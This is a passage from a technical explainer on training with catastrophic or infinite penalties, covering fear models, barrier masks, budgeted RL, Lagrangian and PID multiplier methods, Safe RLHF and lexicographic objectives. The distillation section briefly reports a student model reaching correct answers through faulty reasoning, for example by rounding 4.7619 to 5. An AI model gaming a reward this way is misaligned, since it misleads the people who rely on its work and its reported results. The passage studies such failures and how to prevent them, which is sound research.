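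A larger penalty wouldn't help while falls are missing from the training batches. The researchers rely instead on the second network described earlier, which they call the fear model. It predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the program labels the last k states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of both, so danger stays at half of that network's data however rare it becomes in play. The Q-network then learns from the target

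r + max Q(next state) − λF(next state)

where the maximum is over the next actions and λ sets the strength of the fear. Because F is at most 1, the added penalty never exceeds λ, which was 40 in the hill game and 0.5 in three Atari games.

With the fear model, every network in the hill game eventually stopped falling. In a pole-balancing game, an ordinary network typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while some networks with a fear model had only a few hundred. Others did badly because the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover, so the researchers increased k to 20. Replaying failures more often without a fear model did not improve on the ordinary network.

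The Atari game Seaquest was an exception. The fear model raised the score, but the catastrophe rate ended up similar. The program seemed to lose fewer lives early on and then trade more deaths for points. A penalty of 0.5 may have been too small to prevent this. These were small networks from 2016, and the method assumes that danger builds up over several steps, so it may fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state.

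### Defining an infinite penalty

A designer who doesn't know H, D or K may prefer to make the penalty infinite. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) point out in *Assured RL* that this causes a problem even for a perfectly safe policy, because its expected return can include the zero probability of an unsafe move multiplied by the infinite penalty.

They avoid this by starting with a finite penalty λ and letting it grow:

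value = limit, as λ → ∞, of the average of [discounted rewards − λ × number of unsafe moves]

For any finite penalty λ, an unsafe move with probability zero contributes 0 × λ = 0, so a safe policy keeps its ordinary return. An unsafe move with probability one in a billion contributes −λ/10^9, which falls without limit as λ grows, so the policy's value is −∞ in the limit.

As long as ordinary rewards are bounded, the value splits into two parts:

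value = ordinary return + barrier

The barrier is 0 for a policy that never makes an unsafe move and −∞ for every other policy. It doesn't depend on the rewards, so the program can learn it separately.

### From infinity to a yes-or-no mask

Castellano and colleagues store a barrier value B(s, a) for each action a in each state s. All values start at 0. After a move from s to a new state s′, the program updates

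B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′)

Here d is 1 if the move caused damage and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term log(1 − d) is 0 if there was no damage and log 0 = −∞ if there was. Every term is either 0 or −∞, so the sum never involves infinity minus infinity.

The same rule works without any infinities. An action stays permitted if

- it was permitted before,
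- it caused no damage this time, and
- the next state still has a permitted action.

This yes-or-no mask needs one bit per action in each state. The program chooses only among permitted actions and learns their ordinary returns as usual. No large number enters the loss, so nothing overflows or needs clipping. If a neural network chooses the actions, the mask can set the logits of forbidden actions to −∞, as described earlier.

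When every action in a state is forbidden, the program also forbids any action it finds leading to that state, so prohibitions spread backwards. It can end the episode when it reaches such a state, before the damage occurs.

The researchers tested this in a maze where bumping into a wall counted as unsafe and the shortest route ran through a narrow corridor. They ran it 1,000 times, and did the same with ordinary Q-learning that received a reward of −∞ for each bump. Both learned the route at a similar speed. The number of bumps levelled off with the mask but kept growing without it, because the program explored by picking a random action 10% of the time, and a value of −∞ doesn't stop a random choice.

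The mask doesn't solve the sampling problem, because the program has to cause damage before it can forbid the action responsible. This kind of learning therefore belongs in a simulator. An action that causes damage once in a million attempts stays permitted for a million attempts on average. The rule also never removes a ban, so one false alarm from a faulty sensor would forbid an action permanently.

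### A budget, and a finite stand-in for infinity

Some safety limits apply to a running total, such as the heat that a motor may absorb before it fails. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, handles these by giving the policy an extra input: the budget it has left. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, describe how it works. The budget z starts at d, and each step subtracts its cost:

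z_(t+1) = z_t − cost_t

The program receives the ordinary reward while z is at least 0 and −n once z is negative, where n is much larger than any ordinary reward. The policy must take z as an input because the same action can be acceptable when a large budget remains and forbidden when little is left. This scheme also covers a single catastrophe if its cost exceeds the whole budget.

As the penalty n grows to infinity, the best policy stays within its budget with probability one, if any policy can. This almost-sure constraint is stricter than a limit on the average cost. In practice n is finite, so we still need to determine how large it must be.

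### An almost-sure limit for language models

Zimmer and colleagues apply a limit of this kind to distillation, in which a small language model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). A student rewarded only for correct final answers can learn to reach them by faulty reasoning. In one example, a student calculated 4.7619 and then rounded it to the expected answer of 5.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for differing from the teacher. But this penalty adds up over the whole text, so a student can make up for one bad step with many predictable words. The researchers instead require that, at every length T,

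average of −log(teacher's probability) over the first T tokens ≤ d

With d = −ln(1/4), the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities must stay at 25% or more from the first token onwards. If the teacher gives each of the first three tokens a probability of 50%, the fourth needs a probability of at least 1/32, or about 3%.

Once a text breaks the limit, every continuation of it has also broken the limit, so the program gives a reward of −n from then on. The text so far determines whether this has happened, so the student doesn't need the remaining budget as an input and can work without the teacher after training.

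This prevents later tokens from making up for a bad one, but earlier tokens still can. The paper's bound lets the loss on a single token grow in proportion to its position. After 99 tokens that the teacher considers certain, the loss on the hundredth could be 100 times d. The limit is therefore much stricter at the start of a long answer than at the end.

### Calculating the penalty before it happens

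The penalty also makes the gradient noisy, because one token can change the rest of the return to −n. Zimmer and colleagues reduce this by splitting the return into the reward for the next token and everything after it. The gradient then has two parts:

1. For the next token, the program calculates the expected reward exactly. It adds up the reward of every possible token, multiplied by the student's probability of choosing it, and takes the gradient of the total.
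2. For later tokens, it uses the return from the sampled text, as in an ordinary policy gradient.

The exact calculation is practical because one run of the teacher gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and these determine which tokens would break the limit. Suppose the student has a 1% chance of choosing a forbidden token and n is 20. With sampling, the penalty would appear in about one text in 100. The exact calculation includes 0.01 × (−20) = −0.2 every time, even if the student never chooses the token.

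This method addresses the rare-event problem directly, but only one token ahead. If an early choice makes a violation likely much later, sampling is still the only way to detect that. The method also depends on a teacher that can score every option in advance, and there is no equally easy way to determine which of a drone's manoeuvres would end in a crash.

### What a penalty of 20 achieved

The researchers used n = 20, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They built the method on GRPO, with eight answers per question. If the sampled part normalises returns within each group in the usual way, a much larger n would have changed that part very little.

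The table compares the d = −ln(1/4) version to plain GRPO, which ignores the teacher, except for sound reasoning, where the comparison is to the best rival method. An answer counts as sound if it is correct and another language model finds no error in its steps.

| Student and test | Correct answers: GRPO / limit | Close to teacher: GRPO / limit | Sound reasoning: best rival / limit |
|---|---|---|---|
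| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 34.8% / 34.9% | 28.6% / 81.3% | 29.5% / 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 18.8% / 20.5% | 14.3% / 56.9% | 13.6% / 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM-Symbolic | 76.2% / 76.1% | 1.0% / 83.9% | 64.4% / 65.8% |

The limit kept the students much closer to the teacher without meaningfully reducing correct answers. On GSM-Symbolic, the additive penalty could not achieve both closeness and accuracy. A weight of 0.1 kept 84% of answers close to the teacher, but only 67% of all answers were correct. A weight of 0.001 gave 74% correct answers, but none stayed close. Sound reasoning improved by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. A stricter limit, d = −ln(3/4), reduced correct answers in all three tests.

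"Close to teacher" means staying within d = −ln(1/2) throughout, which is stricter than the limit used to train this version. Zimmer and colleagues report that their method satisfied the constraint almost 100% of the time during training but only about 80% of the time on test problems. The mathematical guarantee requires an infinite n, and the student was trained with a finite one. A failure rate of about 20% may be acceptable for mathematics homework, but not when a failure would be catastrophic.

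### When every option carries some risk

Suppose a drone has two routes to a customer, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash and the other with a one-in-a-thousand chance. With an infinite penalty, both routes have a value of −∞, so comparing their values doesn't favor the safer one. Staying on the ground is also worth −∞ if it carries a tiny risk of a battery fire. In Castellano and colleagues' method, the mask would eventually forbid every action.

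Better arithmetic can't fix this, because the objective no longer ranks the options. Zimmer and colleagues describe the same failure when no policy can meet the limit d. They suggest setting d from an existing student's correct answers, so that at least some good answers satisfy it.

A neural network can have this problem even when a safe action exists. Softmax gives a positive probability to every action with a finite logit. Unless a mask removes all the dangerous actions, every policy the network can represent has some chance of choosing one, so its value is −∞. The language-model students have this problem too, because they always have some chance of writing a forbidden token. With n = 20, training can still distinguish a student that often breaks the limit from one that rarely does.

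Any sufficiently large finite penalty λ makes the program correctly prefer the drone's safer route, because the expected penalty is about λ/1,000 for the riskier route and λ/10^9 for the safer one. The program becomes unable to rank the routes by risk only if λ becomes infinite before it compares them, since both expected penalties are then infinite. If it compares them first and then lets λ grow to infinity, it always favours the lowest risk, however small the difference and however much the delivery is worth. This puts safety first in a strict order of priorities. For random environments where no policy can rule out failure, Massiani and colleagues recommend an alternative such as a limit on the risk.

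### Search methods that use only the order

Some training methods can use infinite losses unchanged because they don't compute a gradient. An evolution strategy such as CMA-ES tries a set of slightly different parameter settings, sorts them by loss and moves towards the best ones. It uses only the order of the losses, so if 7 of 20 candidates cause a catastrophe and get an infinite loss, those 7 rank last and the other 13 are ranked by their everyday loss. The program should replace any NaN with infinity before sorting, because NaN can't be ranked.

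If all 20 candidates have infinite losses, they tie, and the search has no direction to follow. A candidate that rarely causes a catastrophe will also usually pass a short test and then rank above a safer candidate that is slightly worse at the everyday task. These methods tend to need far more trials as the number of parameters grows, so they are rarely practical replacements for gradient descent in large networks.

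## Replacing the penalty with a constraint

A designer who can't say how many parcels a crash is worth may still know what crash rate is acceptable. A constrained formulation uses that rate as a limit. Training reduces the everyday loss subject to the limit, and the program adjusts the weight on crashes during training.

One small problem is enough to compare the methods:

minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1

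The limit lowers the best x from 2 to 1, where the loss would still fall if x could rise.

### Linear, quadratic and exact penalties

The simplest penalty is linear:

(x − 2)² + λ(x − 1)

The lowest point is at x = 2 − λ/2, so a weight of λ = 2 puts it at the limit, x = 1. A weight of 1.9 gives 1.05, which exceeds the limit, and a weight of 4 gives 0, which is needlessly far inside it. The correct weight, 2, is the Lagrange multiplier, which is also the rate at which the best loss would fall if the designer relaxed the limit. For example, moving the limit to 1.01 lowers the best loss from 1 to 0.9801, or by about 2 × 0.01.

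A quadratic penalty adds (c/2)(x − 1)² whenever x is above 1. The lowest point is then

x = 1 + 2/(2 + c)

With this penalty, x settles above the limit for every finite c, because the penalty has no slope at x = 1, where the everyday loss still pushes x upwards with strength 2. At c = 10 the violation is 0.17. Reducing it to one in a million takes a c of about two million, which raises the curvature where x > 1 from 2 to about two million. The learning rate then has to stay below a millionth. At half that rate, x needs about 693,000 steps to get from 0 to the limit. This is the condition-number problem again, and it gets worse as the allowed violation gets smaller.

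A penalty with a kink at the limit avoids this:

(x − 2)² + λ max(x − 1, 0)

For any λ of 2 or more, the lowest point is exactly x = 1. A finite weight can enforce the limit exactly because the penalty's slope jumps from 0 to λ there, so λ only has to match or exceed the steepness of the everyday loss at that point. The finite crash penalties in the previous section work for the same reason.

The kink makes training less smooth. With λ = 3, the gradient pushes x up with strength 2 just below the limit and down with strength 1 just above it, so at a fixed learning rate x keeps moving back and forth across the limit. With λ at a million, each crossing moves x back by about a million times the learning rate. So λ should be only a little above the multiplier, but the designer usually doesn't know the multiplier's value.

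### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian combines a linear term, which can give the exact answer, with a quadratic term, which keeps training stable while the program looks for the right multiplier:

(x − 2)² + λ(x − 1) + (c/2)(x − 1)²

The classic procedure, the method of multipliers, repeats two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and find the x that minimises the whole expression.
2. Replace λ with λ + c(x − 1), or with 0 if that is negative.

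With c = 10, each round divides the remaining error by 6:

| Round | λ at the start | x | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1667 | 0.1667 |
| 2 | 1.6667 | 1.0278 | 0.0278 |
| 3 | 1.9444 | 1.0046 | 0.0046 |
| 8 | 1.99999 | 1.0000006 | 0.0000006 |

Eight rounds bring the violation below one in a million, with a curvature of 12 instead of two million.

When the constraint is an upper limit, here x ≤ 1, the added terms must stop pushing x down once it is far enough below the limit. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the standard rule, which stops the push when x − 1 falls below −λ/c. With λ = 2 and c = 10, the push stops at x = 0.8.

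### Training the model and the multiplier together

Fully minimising a large network's loss in every round would take too long, so most programs take one small step at a time. For the example, the loop is:

1. Measure the violation, x − 1.
2. Add the violation, times the multiplier's own learning rate, to λ. If λ is now negative, set it to 0.
3. Compute the gradient 2(x − 2) + λ and take an ordinary training step on x.
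4. Repeat.

The multiplier rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while it is within it. For a neural network, step 3 is a normal backpropagation step on the weighted sum of the two losses, and the optimiser can still be Adam.

Suppose x and λ both start at 0, with learning rates of 0.1 for x and 1 for λ. On step 4, x passes the limit while λ is still 0. x climbs to 1.44 before λ is large enough to push it back down. λ passes 2 on step 10, but x is still well above 1, so λ keeps growing. λ peaks at 2.66 on step 14, when x has only just returned to the limit. Because λ is still above 2, x keeps falling, to 0.86. λ then falls below 2, and on step 23 x exceeds the limit again.

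Lowering the multiplier's learning rate to 0.1 removes the swings, but x then climbs to 1.75. A multiplier that starts at 0 can reach 2 only as violations add up. The net violation, summed from the first step over the limit, has to equal 2 divided by the multiplier's learning rate. That sum is 2 in the first run and 20 in the second.

### The repair from control theory

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in engineering. A controller that reacts only to the accumulated error, known as integral control, responds late and then overshoots. They add a term for the current error (proportional control) and one for how fast the cost is rising (derivative control). With cost J and limit d, each update is

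I ← max(0, I + J − d)

λ ← max(0, K_P(J − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J − J_previous))

Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary loop. In the example, keeping K_I = 1 and adding K_P = 5 lowers the peak from 1.44 to 1.24, and x then settles at 1 without swinging below it. Also adding K_D = 5 makes the multiplier respond before x exceeds the limit. The multiplier reaches 0.96 while x is still at 0.956, and the first value of x above the limit is 1.07 instead of 1.18.

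Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The ordinary loop overshot or oscillated in most environments. Proportional control damped the swings while keeping rewards high. A very fast integral term also removed the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots collected less reward.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien explain why the proportional term works. With K_P = 5, the gradient on x contains 5(x − 1), which is the gradient of a quadratic penalty with c = 5. They prove that the two methods are equivalent when the program takes one gradient step per multiplier update. A very large K_P therefore brings back the poor conditioning of a very large penalty.

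The two terms may also have very different scales. Stooke and colleagues divide the combined gradient by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce very large steps. They can also rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient before applying λ. After this rescaling, multiplying all rewards by 10 or by 0.1 hardly affected learning. Equalising gradients erased the designer's priority in GradNorm, but here the limit preserves it, because λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit. If λ has to reach a million, though, dividing by 1 + λ leaves the everyday task with about a millionth of its gradient.

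The benefit of the extra terms is disputed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the ordinary loop and the version with proportional, integral and derivative terms, even after considerable tuning. In one driving task, the version with the extra terms had an average safety cost of 13.7 during training, against 16.7 for the ordinary loop, but in the worst 1% of episodes its cost exceeded 83, against 64 for the ordinary loop. The budget method described in the previous section had an average cost of 0.22 on the same task.

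### Logarithmic barriers

A barrier keeps training inside the limit from the start. It adds a term that grows to infinity as x approaches 1:

(x − 2)² − μ log(1 − x)

For small μ, the lowest point is about μ/2 below the limit. The program usually starts with a large μ and reduces it in stages. Unlike the quadratic penalty, the barrier puts the lowest point on the safe side of the limit, but the conditioning is no better. Getting within a millionth of the limit requires a μ of about 0.000002, and the curvature there is again about two million.

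A step that lands outside the limit can ruin the run. With μ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, a step from x = 0.9 goes to 1.02. The loss now takes the logarithm of a negative number, which gives NaN. The gradient may still be finite, because many programs compute the derivative of log(s) as 1/s without checking the sign of s. That gradient pushes x further past the limit. The next step takes x to about 1.72, and x eventually settles near 2.05, further out than it would without the barrier.

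The standard fix is to check each step before accepting it and halve it until it lands inside the limit. Half the step from 0.9 reaches 0.96, which is inside. But this requires a starting point inside the limit and a reliable way to tell whether a point is inside. Stooke and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised policy may not meet the limit, and that noisy cost estimates cause similar problems. If the limit is a crash rate of one in a billion, a single crash in a batch of 1,000 flights makes the estimated rate a million times the limit, and the barrier returns NaN.

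### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue in their position paper that a non-negotiable requirement should be a constraint. They object to the linear penalty with a fixed weight, which is the usual choice in deep learning. They exclude classical methods that penalize only violations, such as the quadratic and exact penalties above.

They object, to begin with, that no weight may give the right answer. Their example is

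minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

With ε = 0.5, the best x is π/6, or about 0.52. But cos x + c sin x rises and then falls across the range, so its minimum is always at an end. A weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is well within the limit but has the highest possible everyday loss. The ordinary multiplier loop also fails here, either oscillating or getting stuck at an end. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every limit they tested by adding a strong proportional term. In augmented-Lagrangian form, the quadratic weight has to exceed about 1.54 when ε = 0.5.

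This objection is weaker for catastrophes that must never happen. If ε were 0, the best x would be 0, and any penalty weight above 1 would produce it. A fixed penalty can be adequate when the acceptable risk is zero and some policy achieves it. It is unreliable when the designer wants to allow a small risk but no more, as in Massiani and colleagues' example of a policy that either always fails or never does.

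Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalty weights are hard to tune. They trained a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The closest gave an average of 75% and classified 74% of the examples correctly. The multiplier loop reached the target at 15 of 20 learning rates on the same grid, with 84% accuracy. Its final multiplier was 1.83. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable weight.

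Their seven-run search for a weight that removes half of a network's connections is weaker evidence that a bad weight does harm, because the network that kept only 25% of its connections was as accurate on its training data as the one that kept 50%. Using a constraint does reduce the number of runs, and each constrained run took only 2 to 5% longer.

Finally, a fixed penalty makes the requirement easy to weaken without anyone noticing. Halving a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated limit to check the result against, whereas raising the permitted rate of unsafe answers from 0.1% to 1% visibly changes the specification.

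A defender of penalties has several replies, most of which the paper itself discusses:

- Some quantities really are preferences. A limit on jerky steering would draw a sharp line where the designer doesn't have one.
- Fixed penalties work with existing training programs and are often good enough. Ramirez and colleagues accept this for preferences but not for requirements.
- Constrained training has problems of its own. The loop can oscillate, mini-batches give noisy estimates of the violation, and damping adds more settings to tune. Their answer is that a penalty faces the same noise and moves the difficulty into choosing the weight.
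- Meeting a limit on the training data doesn't guarantee meeting it afterwards. This is equally true of penalties.

The last reply matters most in safety work. A stated limit makes failure easier to detect, as long as someone tests the trained model on new cases.

### Constrained training of language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the multiplier loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. People judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and the researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

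They first wrote the requirement as a cost of at most zero for every answer. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The program estimates the average from recent answers and adjusts λ accordingly.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint. A more direct test compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjusted multiplier, as judged by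 GPT-4.

A model can meet a limit on average cost while still giving some harmful answers, because harmless answers have negative costs that offset the harmful ones. If 99 answers cost −1 each and one costs +90, the average is −0.09, which meets a limit of zero. The average-cost limit is still common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard objective for constrained RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images, and updates the logarithm of λ so that λ stays positive.

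Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, go back to a fixed weight, but with a kink at the limit:

average reward − λ max(average cost − d, 0)

For rewards between 0 and R, a penalty weight λ of R/ε ensures that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. This bound doesn't require knowing the multiplier, but the weight can be very large. With R = 1 and ε = one in a million, λ has to be a million. In practice, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate fixed weight. Human judges preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons. The researchers had also replaced the earlier cost model, which had flagged harmless advice to call a locksmith as unsafe in their tests, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. They state that their method, too, enforces safety only on average.

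Another weakness is that many guarantees for the multiplier loop apply to the average of all the models produced during training, but developers release a single model, usually the last. In the worked example, x could average 1 while swinging between 0.8 and 1.2. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks guarantees for the final model, using updates related to proportional control.

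*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the limit while the model is writing, balancing reward against cost without changing the model's parameters. It also describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence.

### Limiting how often a model gets worse

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit the share of bad cases instead of the average increase in loss. They study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a new task and may make it less safe. For each example in a safety dataset, they measure how much the loss on the desired safe answer increases. Limiting the average increase to 0.1 would allow 5% of the examples to get worse by 1.9 each. They instead require that at most 5% get worse by more than 0.1.

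A yes-or-no count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a ramp that is never below the count:

average of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) ≤ 0.05

At these settings the ramp simplifies to max(10Δ, 0). The program therefore limits the average increase to 0.005, counting every improvement as zero. This is still an average, but improvements on easy examples can no longer offset increases on others.

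Their method also calculates the multiplier at each step instead of accumulating it. If the ordinary training step stays within the limit, the program takes it unchanged. Otherwise, the program makes the smallest correction needed to stay within it. In the worked example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and their recommended setting, x goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.72, 0.976 and then exactly 1, where the calculated multiplier is 2. x doesn't overshoot because the program has the exact limit. With mini-batches it has only an estimate, so the model can still break the limit, and Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a safety margin.

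They tested the method by fine-tuning three models on data in which half the examples were harmful. The table shows the results for school mathematics, with harmful answers measured by an automatic classifier.

| Model | Harmful answers: before / ordinary / with limit | Correct answers: before / ordinary / with limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% / 63.7% / 36.0% | 17.0% / 63.3% / 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% / 68.1% / 54.8% | 25.0% / 30.0% / 32.5% |
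| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% / 89.4% / 79.4% | 17.5% / 35.5% / 26.8% |

The limit kept harm close to its starting level, but it made two of the models considerably less accurate. The starting level was also high. The "before" models had already gone through a round of safety training, which raised the harmful share from 43.4% to 54.6% for the larger Qwen model and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama. Because the limit only restricts how much worse a model can get, a model that starts out unsafe can stay unsafe.

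### The difficulty with rare catastrophes

If we score a catastrophe as 1 and every other outcome as 0, the average score is the probability of a catastrophe, so averaging does not hide that risk. The remaining problems come from how rarely a catastrophe appears in the program's data.

In the one-parameter model, the multiplier λ takes the place of the penalty strength C, so if one batch in a million contains a catastrophe, λ has to pass about a million before training turns away from the shortcut. The large number is still needed, but the program now has to find it, and the steps on catastrophic batches are as long as before. If the program clips gradients at 1, no value of λ can reverse the push toward the shortcut. λ then keeps growing, which at least alerts the designer. Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that training can't meet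 the limit.

Finding the right λ also requires catastrophes. If each one adds 1,000 to λ, reaching a million takes about 1,000 of them, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not with real drones. Starting λ at a million avoids most of these crashes, but the designer then has to guess a penalty after all. Updating λ in much larger steps gives each catastrophe too much influence. If one catastrophe adds a million and the limit is one in a billion, λ falls by only 0.001 per safe batch and takes a billion safe batches to return to zero.

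Even a finished model is hard to check. If a drone makes n flights without a crash, the designer can be 95% confident only that its crash rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion crash-free flights. Importance sampling can reduce this number if the simulator includes every kind of crash that happens in reality. The masks and budgets of the previous section apply the limit to every episode instead of the average, but learning a mask by trial and error also requires seeing the damage first.

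A designer can instead limit a more common event that tends to come before a crash, such as flying within two metres of a person. Violations then occur often enough for the program to adjust the multiplier and check the result. This does not protect against crashes that happen without a near miss, such as those caused by a sudden battery failure.

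## Putting safety first in a strict order of priorities

Limiting the crash rate requires a designer to choose the limit, often when nobody knows how low the rate could go. A lexicographic objective avoids that choice. It makes the crash rate as low as possible and uses the everyday loss only to choose among options that tie for the lowest rate. The name comes from the way words are sorted in a dictionary, by first letter and then by the second only when the first letters match.

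Each option gets a list of scores in order of priority, and two options are compared on the first score where they differ. Suppose a drone's plans are scored first on crash probability and then on the number of parcels delivered. A plan with a crash probability of 0.001 that delivers 5 parcels beats one with a crash probability of 0.002 that delivers a million.

### When finite weights are enough

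A program could try to get the same ranking from a single number, W × safety + everyday value. This works if W times the smallest possible difference in safety exceeds the largest possible difference in everyday value:

W > R/d

Here R is the range of the everyday value and d is the smallest nonzero difference in safety. If the everyday value runs from 0 to 100 and safety is a whole number of crashes avoided, any W above 100 is enough. No finite W works if R has no upper limit, or if two options can differ in safety by an arbitrarily small amount, as crash probabilities can even though they stay between 0 and 1.

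Replacing the weighted sum with another formula wouldn't help. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that no function can assign a number to every point of a lexicographically ordered square and preserve the order. Such a function would need a non-overlapping stretch of the number line for each value of the first score. Each stretch would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more values between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

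Computer arithmetic also limits how widely the weights can be spread. Suppose there are five levels of priority, each outweighing the next by 1,000, so the weights run from 1 to 10^12. Near 10^12, neighbouring float32 numbers are 65,536 apart, so a sum that includes the top level loses the two lowest levels, whose weights are 1 and 1,000, to rounding. Float64 can hold all five levels, but if each level has its own parameters and similar curvature before weighting, the condition number is still 10^12.

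### Optimising one objective at a time

A program can avoid these problems by never adding the scores together, so each one keeps its natural size. Search methods that use only the order of the candidates can sort the lists of scores directly. A program can also minimise the top loss first, then the next one while holding the top loss at its best value, and so on.

In *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems*, Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2021) point out drawbacks of optimizing the objectives one at a time. The program has to solve a separate problem for each objective, and each problem has one more constraint than the last. The added constraints can also change the type of problem. If the top loss is quadratic, holding it at its best value adds a curved constraint, which may require a slower algorithm.

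A neural network can handle both objectives in one step by removing the part of the everyday gradient that conflicts with safety. If g₁ is the safety gradient and g₂ the everyday gradient, the program uses

g₂ − [(g₁ · g₂)/‖g₁‖²] g₁

With g₁ = (1,000,000, 0) and g₂ = (3, 1), this gives (0, 1). The size of the penalty cancels, so a very large one does no harm. But on a batch without a catastrophe, g₁ is zero, so the program removes nothing and the everyday gradient takes full effect. The program must also avoid dividing by zero in this case.

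### Reinforcement learning with ordered rewards

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two kinds of algorithm for this. One predicts a separate return for each reward and chooses an action as follows:

1. Start with all the actions.
2. Find the highest predicted return for the top reward, and keep only the actions within a tolerance τ of it.
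3. Repeat with the next reward, using only the remaining actions.
4. Choose at random among the actions left at the end.

Suppose the top-priority reward is −1 for a crash, and three routes have predicted safety returns of −0.0010, −0.0011 and −0.2. Their everyday returns are 2, 5 and 10. With τ = 0.0005, the program keeps the two safer routes and takes the one worth 5. With τ = 0, it keeps only the safest route, which is worth 2.

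When the program learns the everyday returns, it assumes that its later actions will also pass the safety filter. Otherwise it would count rewards from dangerous actions that it will never take.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm reaches a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the program tries every action in every state infinitely often. Those actions include the catastrophic ones, so the guarantee covers the final policy but not safety during learning. The tolerance must also be smaller than any difference between the true values of two actions (presumably excluding exact ties, which would make the condition impossible to meet). A designer usually can't check in advance whether the tolerance is small enough.

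For any other tolerance, they show that the final policy's return on the top-priority reward falls short of the best possible by at most τ/(1 − γ), and the same bound holds for the second reward. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall can reach 0.1, so a tolerance that allows an extra crash risk of 0.1% per decision could add up to about 10%. To keep the total below one in a billion, τ would have to be 10^−11, and the predictions would have to be accurate enough to distinguish differences that small.

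The other algorithm trains a policy directly. It improves the everyday return subject to the condition that the safety return stays within τ of the level already reached, and it enforces this with a multiplier, as in the previous section. It trains on all the rewards at once but gives the lower ones learning rates that shrink faster. With two rewards whose learning rates are r₁ and r₂, the weight on safety relative to the everyday task is

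r₁/r₂ + λ

Since r₂ shrinks faster than r₁, this ratio grows without bound. The weight is finite at every step, so the order becomes strict only in the limit. This version inherits the guarantees of the algorithm it builds on. For example, if that algorithm finds a local optimum for a single reward, the lexicographic version finds one for the ordered list of rewards.

In randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. Skalse and colleagues also compared their algorithms with three constrained ones on tasks with a safety cost:

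- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** The lexicographic algorithms all learned fairly safe policies. The value-based one also earned more reward than the other safe methods.
- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares**, where 10% of moves were random. The value-based algorithm was the safest of all but earned no reward. The policy-based ones were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most.
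- **Driving through a busy intersection.** Every algorithm had about as many collisions as a driver choosing actions at random, although they did learn to reach the destination more often.

The researchers describe the intersection result as failing gracefully, because the program improved the second objective when the first was too hard. This is the wrong way to fail when the first objective is to prevent a catastrophe. A car that can't learn to avoid collisions should stay parked, but a strict order doesn't ensure this if training can't find the safer policy.

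### Arithmetic with infinite and infinitesimal numbers

A weighted sum can express a strict order if the weights are infinitely far apart. This requires a different kind of infinity from the one in floating-point arithmetic. Let ω be an infinite number, larger than every ordinary number, and let η = 1/ω be infinitesimal, smaller than every positive ordinary number but above zero. These numbers follow the usual rules of algebra, so ω − ω is 0, 0 × ω is 0, and

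(2ω + 5) − (2ω + 3) = 2

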